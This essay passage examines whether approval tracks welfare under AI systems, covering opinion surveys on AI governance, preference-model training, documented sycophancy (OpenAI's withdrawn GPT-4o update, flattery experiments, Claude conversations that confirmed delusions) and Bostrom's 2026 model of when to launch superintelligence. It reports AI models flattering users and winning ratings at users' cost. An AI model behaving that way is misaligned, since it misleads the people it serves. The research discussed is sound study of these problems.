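More than a third of the ninth-round participants thought AI could decide better than their representatives. When the researchers told people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One of the most widely shared explanations was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. Like Ana, these participants objected to AI having the authority, so their refusal is poor evidence of how well they would live under AI government.

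Some respondents may not have believed the assumption that the government would be perfectly accurate. Some of Weijers's students similarly resisted the terms of the experience machine, and people may find a perfectly accurate government even harder to imagine. YouGov (2026) found in the spring that only 23% of American citizens trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions.

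### Whether people expect to gain

Questions about personal benefit come closest to welfare. In IE University's 2025 survey, 54.6% of respondents thought AI was more likely to make their working life easier, and 45.4% thought it was more likely to threaten their job and income. Respondents who expected AI to make their job easier and later eliminate it had to choose one answer. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that most Europeans think digital technologies, including AI, have a positive impact on their jobs and quality of life. Those answers are partly judgements made after experience, because people already use such technologies, but they concern tools rather than government by AI.

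People's use of AI is also weak evidence of whether they want it to govern. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of American adults had used a major AI tool and 27% used one every day, but 48% of the daily users were worried about AI. Nearly a third of employed adults said their job required them to use AI, so they may use it only because they want to keep their jobs.

One small poll did cover whether people would be better off. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Supercooperation' Workshop Takeaways* describes 57 workshop participants voting on 33 statements. They disagreed most with the statement that by 2036 humans will be better off handing decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want. A participant could have disagreed with the prediction itself or only with the unflattering reason given for it.

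Even with clearer wording, that statement would measure what people *expect* their welfare to be. Riis and colleagues could check healthy people's forecasts against the moods of dialysis patients, but these forecasts can't be checked that way because nobody lives under an AI government.

### Claimants and everyone else

National averages are also misleading when a policy affects some people much more than others. Governments have started to use AI to decide who receives welfare benefits, which can shorten the wait but can also mean more people are wrongly refused. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested who would accept that trade-off.

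In the first study, 987 Americans, a fifth of them benefit claimants, compared an AI with a public servant who took eight weeks. The AI was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. People rated 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept about 2.4 percentage points more error for each week saved. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use the AI in all 36 combinations, by an average of 5.9 points. In a second study, of 1,462 people in the UK, the gap was 5.7 points.

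That is a modest difference on a 100-point scale, but averaging nearly hides it. Claimants were only about a fifth of the American sample, so the overall average was about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'. A ministry that used the overall average to choose an error rate would mostly be following the preferences of non-claimants.

Asking non-claimants to be considerate wouldn't easily fix this. The researchers told some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points in the US and by 4.2 points in the UK, even though the UK participants earned three pence for each close guess. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, made no detectable difference. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly.

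In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and gave accuracy slightly less weight. Having more to lose from errors therefore doesn't seem to explain why claimants are warier. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants don't recognise.

The experiment measured what claimants prefer, so it can't show that they would be worse off with AI. Getting money sooner might benefit some of them more than they expect. Still, they have the best claim to be heard, because they suffer from both the delays and the errors. Similarly, many decisions by an AI government would mainly affect a particular group, whose views on them matter most. Of the Collective Intelligence Project's participants, 70.6% said AI should never set a criminal sentence, but most of them will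 presumably never receive one.

### Present values or reflection

Researchers have also asked the public whether a powerful AI should follow people's present values or what they would think after reflection, a version of the question behind Yudkowsky's extrapolation proposal. Before ChatGPT was released, one team described three very capable systems to 1,000 Americans: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. Participants then judged five ways of choosing each system's instructions.

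The most popular instruction was for the AI to consider many possible outcomes and take the action it believed best for society. The least popular was to let the company that built the AI choose. Participants were fairly happy for an AI assistant to follow its users' values, but less happy for an AI government adviser to do so. Doing what the users would do after thinking for a very long time was about as popular as asking a wide range of people what they prefer.

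The researchers took this to suggest that people might accept an AI guided by some process of reflection. But the winning option relies on the AI's own judgement and doesn't require any person to reflect. The researchers had also told participants that the AI was extremely wise and very good at carrying out the intent of its instructions, which removes most of the usual reasons to distrust an AI.

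In related surveys, people rated several ways of settling moral disagreements, including democracy, expert debate and thinking for a long time. On average, they expected every method to eventually agree with their present view. It is easier to defer to reflection if you expect it to prove you right, but this wasn't the only reason for their support. When the researchers asked them to suppose that a method would reach the opposite of their view on abortion, they still agreed on average that most of the methods would produce good policy. They no longer agreed when smart, benevolent AIs were making the decisions instead of humans.

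### What a majority in a poll can establish

Pollsters can reduce the problem of missing trade-offs by describing the trade-offs before asking their questions. Lundgren and Tallberg began each set of choices with a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) used a questionnaire that took about 20 minutes and gave people background information and arguments for and against each policy. The answers should be better considered, but they also depend on which arguments the researchers include, much as an idealised judge's verdict can depend on which facts she learns and in what order. Nor do they describe the opinions of the general public, who haven't read the arguments.

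Many people seem to need the background. In the Rutgers survey, 59% of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average respondents correctly judged only 48% of 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. Random guessing would average 50%.

People's opinions of AI also respond to politics. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. Some people may have been reporting their confidence in whoever was in charge of the technology.

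Despite these problems, some results recur across surveys with different wording and sponsors. Most Americans, including majorities of both parties in the Rutgers survey, want stricter control of AI than they think there is now. When people can choose AI that helps them decide, very few prefer AI that decides for them. These are prior judgements, and experience might change them as it did in Stockholm, but the evidence does not show that the public already accepts government by AI.

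Elected politicians have reason to heed these opinions even when they predict welfare poorly, because in a democracy people's principles count as well as their interests. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that regulation is more likely to keep public trust if it matches people's preferences, and that the American emphasis on innovation and self-regulation matches those preferences least well, even among Americans.

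A legislature still can't treat a poll as a decision. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes deliberative democracy as a tradition in which a collective decision is legitimate because of the quality of the reasoning behind it, and adding up preferences isn't enough. Someone who accepts only the authority of elections and referendums would also reject a poll as a decision. The 41% of young voters who supported the Rasmussen proposal had not heard a campaign against it, and nobody was going to act on their answer. Support of 60% would have been a reason to debate the proposal, but it would not have authorized putting an AI in power.

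## AI advice that users approve of to their cost

Polls mostly record what people think of AI systems they have never lived under. Companies that make AI assistants also collect opinions from people who have just used one, often as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and may use these ratings to train the assistant. Training it to win approval makes the ratings a less reliable sign of how good it is, because some ways of winning approval may do users no good.

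### Training on ratings

Developers train a language model on a huge amount of text, then adjust it to give better answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines a common way of doing this. Developers collect people's judgements of which answers are better and train a second model, the preference model, to predict those judgements. The assistant then writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the developers adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now also use examples generated from written principles, but human ratings are still central.

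To learn from people's choices, a developer has to assume something about how those choices relate to what people value. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common assumption is that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes slip at random. If answers A and B are worth U_A and U_B to the person choosing, the chance that she picks A is

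1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B)))

where β measures how reliable her choices are. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β rises she becomes more certain to pick the better answer. Suppose 60% of people choose a flattering answer over a candid one. With β set to 1, the developer will infer that the flattering answer is worth about 0.41 more (the natural logarithm of 60/40), and training will make flattery more likely.

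The formula allows for random slips but not for a mistake that most people make in the same direction. If people choose the flattering answer because it is nicer to read, even though the candid one would have helped them more, the developer will still record the flattering answer as better. The developer also cannot easily work out people's biases from the same data, because very different combinations of preferences and errors can predict the same choices.

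Users also tend to rate answers quickly, so an answer that pleases someone today and leads her into a bad decision next month has probably already received a thumbs-up. AI researchers call an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much *sycophancy*.

### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

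OpenAI had added a new reward to the training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, the automated test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt something was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone than flattery, and none of the tests the update had to pass measured flattery. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on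 Monday. It later called the launch "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This was OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company had changed several things at once, so it is uncertain how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The account also includes no figures on whether users were worse off. It does show that OpenAI treated approval as a reason to launch and later decided this was an error. The test users may have been right about what they liked, since someone can enjoy each compliment and still not want an adviser who compliments everyone.

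### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. They first measured how common such advice was in 11 AI models. From a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, they selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged that the poster was. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, says that rates of sycophancy have been falling from one generation of models to the next.

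In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. Each read an AI response that either supported their actions or said they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. Everyone then answered questions, mostly on 7-point scales. The table gives the average ratings of people with the supportive AI, relative to those of people with the critical one.

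| What people rated | Imagined dispute | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise, make things better or change | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the AI's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

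People therefore gave better ratings to the AI that left them less willing to repair the relationship. They also didn't seem to recognise the flattery, since they described the supportive AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), the version published in *Science*, added an experiment in which 801 people read responses that supposedly came from either an AI or another person. Supportive responses again made people 43% surer that they were right and 21% less willing to make amends. Telling people that an AI had written the response made no detectable difference to either effect.

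In the live conversations, however, the critical AI was told to treat the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable, so the results combine the effects of flattery and condemnation. A tactful AI that took neither side might have left people almost as willing to apologise as the critical one, or hardly more willing than the flattering one. Given how harsh the critical AI was, the 9% difference in quality ratings also looks small. If people rate an AI that condemns them nearly as highly as one that supports them, a candid but kind AI might lose very little approval.

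People in the live experiment may not have been in the wrong. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and had only the user's side of each. Some participants may have been correct to feel more in the right and less inclined to apologise.

### When advice goes further than flattery

The experiments lasted minutes and used models given special instructions. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used AI to analyse 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't her own, or with actions that went against her values. They call this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

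Only about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. But Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users typically asked questions such as whether a partner was manipulative or what to text him, and accepted the answer.

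To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The results were different when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and then told Claude "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Some had become convinced that they were under surveillance. Most of those who acted on such beliefs expressed no regret.

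The study can't show that users approve at first and change their minds once they see the consequences, because it compared different conversations and didn't ask users to rate the same one again later. The researchers also used expressions of regret to help identify conversations that harmed someone's actions or values, so the low ratings of those conversations aren't surprising. People who give ratings may differ from other users, too.

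Users' high ratings of disempowering answers don't necessarily mean that training will make those answers more common. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude then generated 32 answers to each, and the researchers selected the ones that the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed how common disempowering answers were, so this preference model neither favoured them, as users' ratings might suggest, nor discouraged them.

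### Which results are about welfare

Most of what these researchers measured was approval or intention rather than welfare. Thumbs-up ratings, trust and willingness to return are forms of approval. Willingness to apologise is an intention, and much of the benefit of an apology may go to the other person. Apologising could even be bad for the user if that person mistreats her.

On a hedonistic theory, flattery might make people slightly better off, at least for an evening, but a hedonist would also consider how they felt in the following weeks. An objective list theorist who counts knowledge as a good can say that a user who falsely believes she did nothing wrong is already worse off. A desire theorist can point out that many people ask for advice because they want an outside view. Someone who mistakes flattery for an outside view hasn't got what she wanted, much like Parfit's man who never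 learns that his friends are deceiving him.

Trials that measure well-being over a longer period give more direct evidence. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to users' well-being. In one, people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off. This suggests that advice can help people less than their approval implies, but it doesn't show that the advice harms them.

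The clearest evidence of harm is in the conversations where users acted on delusions. According to the AI-generated summaries, some lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble. Nobody checked these accounts against the users' lives. If they are accurate, these people, including those who remained grateful to Claude, are worse off on almost any theory of welfare.

### Replacing preferences as the target

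Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object even if the ratings were better, because they oppose making preference satisfaction an AI's purpose. They call this approach *preferentist*, whether the AI serves one person's preferences or combines those of many.

They argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, often at the moment someone asks, so a recorded preference leaves out much of what matters to them. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her brother. She may want reassurance tonight, but she also wants to stay close to him and to be honest with herself. She may have no fixed rate at which she would trade one of these for another, yet giving each of the AI's answers a single score only makes sense if she has one. Her preferences may also change by next week, and then it is unclear which ones the AI should satisfy. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't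 help here, because it covers how to pursue preferences consistently but not which preferences are acceptable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should instead meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in how the AI behaves should negotiate and agree on these standards. If they agreed that a good assistant is candid, the AI could tell the woman she had been unfair even if she would have rated reassurance higher.

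This still relies on people's approval, though of the standards instead of each answer. That is an improvement, for much the same reason that Parfit trusted an addict's preference about her whole life over her craving each morning. But people may endorse candour in general and then switch to an assistant that flatters them. It would also be hard for millions of users to negotiate anything, so a few people would probably speak for the rest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they aim to set out a research agenda, not to argue decisively for any one claim.

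### Preferences that the AI has induced

An assistant could also get higher ratings by changing what its users want. Suppose Leila asks for help because she wants to write better letters. If the assistant teaches her, the work is slow and she rates the help 6 out of 10. If it writes every letter for her, she gradually stops caring about writing and rates the help 9. A developer who maximises her final rating will choose the second approach, even though she might have rated it 3 on the day she started.

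That doesn't prove that the second approach is worse for her. Sharma and colleagues observe that people who use satellite navigation and forget how to steer by the stars haven't necessarily lost anything important. But her final rating can't settle whether she is worse off, because the assistant helped to produce the preferences behind it. Ruan (2026) makes this point about economists who infer welfare from choices in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. An AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it has created or strengthened, so people's choices are "not always exogenous evidence of welfare", where "exogenous" means coming from outside the system.

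Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want developers to plan for this influence. They distinguish passing wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and lasting values, and argue that interaction with AI can change all of them. In their model, each AI action affects both the world and how people will later evaluate it. They therefore want developers to regulate how people's preferences develop over time, as well as satisfy the preferences people have at any one moment. People should endorse these changes on reflection, and the changes should rest on good evidence and involve no manipulation.

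Kanwal and Tran would allow some influence. Schools and anti-smoking campaigns deliberately shape what people want, and few people object. But an AI could also influence how people reflect when they decide whether to endorse its effects on them, as conditioning does in *Brave New World*. The requirements about evidence and manipulation help, but someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation.

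Ruan would instead judge an AI system by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. By this standard, Leila's assistant would have to do more than please her. The standard avoids relying on preferences that the AI has induced, but it brings back the familiar disagreement about which things make a life good.

### The case for trusting users

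All these proposals let someone other than the user help decide what is good for her, and in practice this will often be the company that makes the AI. That is a strong reason to keep users' preferences as the guide. The woman who quarrelled with her brother knows their history and what she can bear to hear tonight, while the company has at most a transcript and has its own reasons to want her as a customer.

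The user studies also show how hard it would be for a company to choose a better standard. Cheng and colleagues measured flattery partly by comparing models' answers with those of Reddit users and advice columnists. They say the human answers probably reflect American norms, and they didn't propose these answers as an ideal. A company that trained its assistant to match them would be applying those norms to users in other countries too.

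Sharma and colleagues share the worry about paternalism. They think people have to discover their own values, and that an AI could disempower users by substituting its own values for theirs, even if the aim was to help them. They also accept that deferring to someone isn't always a mistake, and that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Yet their test of the preference model counted a direct answer to a request for a moral judgement as disempowering, but not a refusal or a reply that turned the question back to the user. A person who asks whether she behaved badly may want an answer, and may be able to weigh it as she would weigh a friend's. The AI that classified the answers was also unreliable, sometimes treating identical advice differently only because one version added something like "but you know best". If a company trained its assistant to score well with this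 classifier, the assistant might add more disclaimers without giving better advice.

The case for trusting users' approval is strongest on questions about how they should live, and much weaker when their approval depends on a factual mistake. An assistant doesn't impose its idea of a good life on a frightened man by telling him there is no good evidence that anyone is following him. If he gives that response a thumbs-down, his rating is a poor reason to train the assistant to agree with him.

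Companies can also keep user ratings and improve them. They could ask users about the same advice again a month later, or ask what they think of the assistant as a whole. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users periodically. Cheng and colleagues think people might like flattery less once they could recognize it. The user would still be the judge, though with more experience and better information, so these changes would do little for someone who still believes a month later in the conspiracy that the AI confirmed.

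### From one conversation to a society

Users give a thumbs-up to a short exchange with an assistant that they can close whenever they like, so a 9% difference in ratings of advice about quarrels can't predict how people would rate living under institutions run by AI. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the effects of many small distortions add up over the years, and that people might not notice. But they examined conversations separately and didn't follow anyone over time, so this remains a hypothesis.

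As with AI advice, people's approval of an AI government is weaker evidence that it is good for them the more successfully developers have trained it to win approval by means other than benefiting people. Suppose half of all possible AI governments would be good for people, and that people would approve of 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Approval of a particular government would then raise the chance that it is good from 50% to 75%. If developers had trained all these systems to win approval, and people would approve of 85% of the bad ones and still 90% of the good ones, approval would raise the chance only to about 51%. The real numbers are unknown.

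Researchers detected flattery in these studies partly because they could compare the AI's answers with those of people who weren't using it. The Reddit users who judged the disputes had presumably formed their views of right and wrong mostly without AI. If most people took moral advice from the same few assistants for a generation, their verdicts would partly reflect that advice, and researchers would find it harder to tell that anything had changed.

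## Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people now alive

Someone who distrusts approval as evidence of welfare can try to estimate welfare directly. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who devised the reversal test with Ord, does this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when launching superintelligence, roughly an AI far more capable than any human, would be best for people now alive.

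Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. A patient with severe heart disease may reasonably accept a substantial chance of dying during an operation, because she will soon die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom thinks the more common comparison with Russian roulette is misleading, because it implies that the people taking the risk would otherwise be safe.

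Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in this paper. If a launch killed everyone, he would count as lost only the years that people now alive had left, not the lives of people who would have been born later. His earlier work gave these future people enormous weight, and he leaves an analysis that includes them for another time.

### The simplest model

Suppose a person can expect to live L more years without superintelligence and M more years if a launch succeeds, and that the launch has a probability p of killing everyone at once. After a launch she has a 1 − p chance of M more years and otherwise has none, so on average she can expect (1 − p)M. Launching therefore raises her life expectancy when

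(1 − p)M > L, or p < 1 − L/M

Bostrom sets L at 40 by rounding the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. For M, he supposes that new medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. The cut-off is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

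At a 97% risk of death, a launch gives each person 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 expected years, two more than the 40 she has now. She would almost certainly die the same day, and the average reaches 42 only because she would live so long if she survived.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that ageing would end. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, M would be 60 and the cut-off would fall to 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and other deaths unrelated to ageing, but the 33% cut-off is more relevant for a reader who doubts that ageing can be cured.

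Years can also differ in how good they are. Health economists allow for this with quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in worse health counts as less. The time trade-off questions that researchers put to colostomy patients are one way of finding the weights. Bostrom gives a year of life before the launch the weight q₀ and a year afterwards the weight q₁, which changes the condition to

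p < 1 − (q₀L)/(q₁M)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the cut-off rises from 97% to nearly 99%. If the launch adds only 20 years of life, the same doubling in quality raises it from 33% to 67%.

Bostrom assumes these weights rather than asking people for them. He supposes that life might become twice or ten times as good, and the reasons it would be that much better have to come from a theory of welfare. Hedonists and objective list theorists can both use the formula with their own weights.

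### Caring less about distant years

Many people care less about a benefit the further off it is. If someone discounts the future at a yearly rate ρ and has a constant yearly risk of death m, her remaining life is worth 1/(m + ρ) present years to her. Without superintelligence, m is 1/40, or 0.025, so at a discount rate of 3% her remaining life is worth 1/0.055, or about 18 present years. After a successful launch it is worth about 33. That is less than twice as much, compared with 35 times as much without discounting, and the cut-off is now 44%.

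People may also be unwilling to gamble what they have for a much longer life. Bostrom represents this by raising the QALYs in each outcome to the power 0.74, so doubling them makes the outcome only about 1.67 times as valuable. The table gives the highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching. The figures that include discounting follow from the formulas in his appendices.

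| Life expectancy after success | Quality of life | Discounting and risk aversion | Highest worthwhile risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | same as now | none | 33% |
| 1,400 years | same as now | none | 97% |
| 1,400 years | twice as good | none | 99% |
| 1,400 years | same as now | 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 1,400 years | twice as good | 3% discount rate | 72% |
| 1,400 years | twice as good | 3% discount rate and risk aversion | 61% |

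Discounting makes the largest difference among the 1,400-year cases, but it is doubtful whether it belongs in a calculation of welfare. A good year at age 900 is still a good year for the person living it. Parfit's idea that personal identity has degrees might justify some discounting, because a person's self nine centuries from now could be only weakly connected to their present self. Otherwise, the discount rate describes what people prefer. The cut-off therefore falls from 97% to 44% when we count how much people now care about their future years instead of counting the years themselves, before we consider whether they care about anyone else.

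The allowance for risk aversion is probably too small. With a power of 0.74 and no discounting, a person with 40 years left should accept a coin flip that gives her 102 years on heads and kills her immediately on tails. Many people would surely refuse. The 0.74 comes from studies in health economics, and it's hard to know whether it applies to lives of 1,400 years.

### Waiting for a safer launch

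Developers could also wait while researchers make a launch safer, though people would die in the meantime. Bostrom models this by supposing that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. In the version without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. If the danger is already below this level, waiting costs more expected years than it saves.

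According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if safety work reduces the danger by 10% a year, people should wait about eight months when the initial risk is 20% and about nine years when it is 50%. In both cases they would launch with a roughly 19% chance of killing everyone still alive. A short wait is enough if safety work is extremely fast, and waiting usually helps little if it is extremely slow. The longest waits come when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

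In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that researchers would learn fastest once they had a finished system to test. He therefore suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban.

### Whose life expectancy

L is an average, but the best choice varies widely between people. With a 3% discount rate and no change in the quality of life, the same formula gives a cut-off of about 76% for someone with 10 expected years left and 31% for someone with 70. A launch with a 50% risk would be good for the first person and bad for the second. Bostrom says people who are old, ill, poor or miserable generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off would favour launching sooner.

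Bostrom doesn't expect people's stated preferences to follow this pattern reliably. An old person might want to wait for the sake of a grandchild, and people can disagree about the risk or misunderstand their own interests. So an old person's opposition doesn't prove that an early launch would be bad for her.

Living to 1,400 would also be worth much less if life past seventy or so added little. Bostrom suspects that people who think this are associating old age with illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up time, much as healthy people underestimated dialysis patients' moods. The study is good evidence about life at 80, but there is no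 such evidence about whether life would still be worth living at 900, because nobody has lived that long.

### What could make people worse off

In the model, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone the benefits. Readers of the paper pointed out other possible outcomes, some of which would change the cut-off a lot.

The benefits might not reach everyone. If one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years. The cut-off would be 77% instead of 97%, and nine people in ten would have taken the risk without gaining anything.

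Failure could also be worse than death. An AI system, or a small group of people controlling one, might keep others alive in misery. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good, the cut-off would fall to 49%. However, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from what people want, might not kill everyone. People could then tolerate a higher risk of misalignment, though that depends on how the survivors would live.

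People might also get much longer lives without superintelligence, which would give them more to lose. Bostrom finds that this possibility strengthens the case for waiting. If effective treatments for ageing were on the way, most people could expect to live to see a much later and safer launch. Critics complained that he treats this possibility as a variation on the main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

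The calculation supports the claim that launching would raise the average expected welfare of people now alive, even at a high risk of failure, if success would give everyone centuries of good life, failure would be no worse than death, and nothing else would extend people's lives much. The inequality is sound, so anyone who rejects this conclusion about welfare has to reject one of the conditions or the use of averages. To accept the conclusion and still oppose launching, a person has to say that welfare isn't all that matters.

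### What existing people want

A person-affecting view can count people's welfare or their preferences. On the *welfare version*, a future is better for existing people if their lives go better. On the *preference version*, it is better for them if more of what they want happens, including what they want for people who don't exist yet. If someone alive now wants humanity to continue, the preference version counts extinction against a launch because it would frustrate her wish, even though the view doesn't count the unborn directly. Bostrom's model uses the welfare version but adds discounting and risk aversion based on people's preferences about their own lives.

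The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected to this when Bostrom posted the paper online. He pointed out that ordinary people also want to live in a world they understand, for their children to have happy lives, and for the world not to end, none of which a QALY measures. He thought even the surgery comparison left out the patient's preferences and let a utilitarian planner decide when to operate.

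Bostrom replied that he didn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible view, and that it was worth working out what each part implies. He agreed that concern for one's children is a reason to wait, but said that concern for one's parents is a reason to hurry, and he concludes in the paper that such concerns may roughly cancel out. He set aside the wish for the world to continue, leaving it to a separate analysis of extinction. He thought that AI might help people understand the world by explaining things better, and that most people already use devices they don't understand.

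The reply about families is reasonable, since old people have children and young people have parents. But the wish for humanity to continue is different, because hardly anyone has an opposite wish to offset it. Leaving that wish to a separate analysis is legitimate if the aim is to isolate one consideration, but the results then don't give the best launch date by existing people's own preferences.

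Bostrom also denied that he had taken the decision away from the patient. He said his analysis was independent of who ought to decide. A patient can make the final choice and still want someone to work out the odds.

Another critic, Oliver Habryka, was much harsher, and compared the person-affecting view to that of someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing other people. This was unfair, since the view counts every living person and not only oneself. His argument about earlier generations was better. Suppose a medieval king had good reason to think that an elixir had a 5% chance of giving everyone alive 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing them all. By the simplest model, the king should have given it to them, since 5% of 1,400 years is 70 years. Everyone born since would probably never have existed, and that would not have counted against doing so.

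### Do the two versions coincide?

One commenter defended Bostrom by arguing that the welfare and preference versions give much the same answer in practice, because people care mostly about themselves, their families and their friends. The commenter's evidence was that birth rates are falling around the world, people save and spend as if the distant future mattered little to them, and most political arguments are about people alive now. The commenter considered climate change a partial exception, but said that even concern about it has not led voters to give up cheap fossil fuels. The commenter accepted that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but doubted that it outweighs their interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease or saving their parents' lives.

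Habryka thought the concern was strong, though not very coherent. Governments plan decades ahead for climate change and require nuclear waste to stay contained for centuries. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. The welfare version doesn't easily explain why, unless the lack of children would make the last generation's own lives much worse.

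Bostrom answered that governments still act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live, citing the debts they leave to later generations. Habryka agreed that people don't care about everyone equally, but said this was very different from being indifferent to extinction. He is right that most people are at neither extreme.

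The behavioural evidence shows less than the commenter claimed. A couple who decide against a third child have learned something about the cost of children, and their decision has almost no effect on whether humanity survives. Similarly, someone can drive to work while hoping that the world stops burning petrol. The preferences revealed by these small personal choices are little evidence of what the same people would choose if humanity's survival depended on it.

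Even moderate concern for humanity's survival can lower the cut-off considerably. Someone with a 3% discount rate who expects no improvement in the quality of life has a cut-off of 44%. If humanity's survival matters to her as much as her own remaining life, her cut-off falls to about 28%, assuming humanity would survive without superintelligence. Bostrom would question that assumption, because he expects other technologies to become more dangerous and thinks superintelligence could protect people from them.

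Concern for future generations also affects when to launch. One reader recalculated Bostrom's results for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. Suppose the initial risk is 50%, safety work reduces it by 5% a year, and nobody discounts the future. Someone who considers only her own life expectancy should launch in about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 32%. If she would give up a tenth of that life expectancy, she can wait about 22 years, until the risk is 16%. Her life expectancy would still be almost 700 years, so the sacrifice might not feel very large.

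These examples show that the two versions coincide only if people's concern for the future is weak. They don't establish how strong that concern is, and neither side had measured it.

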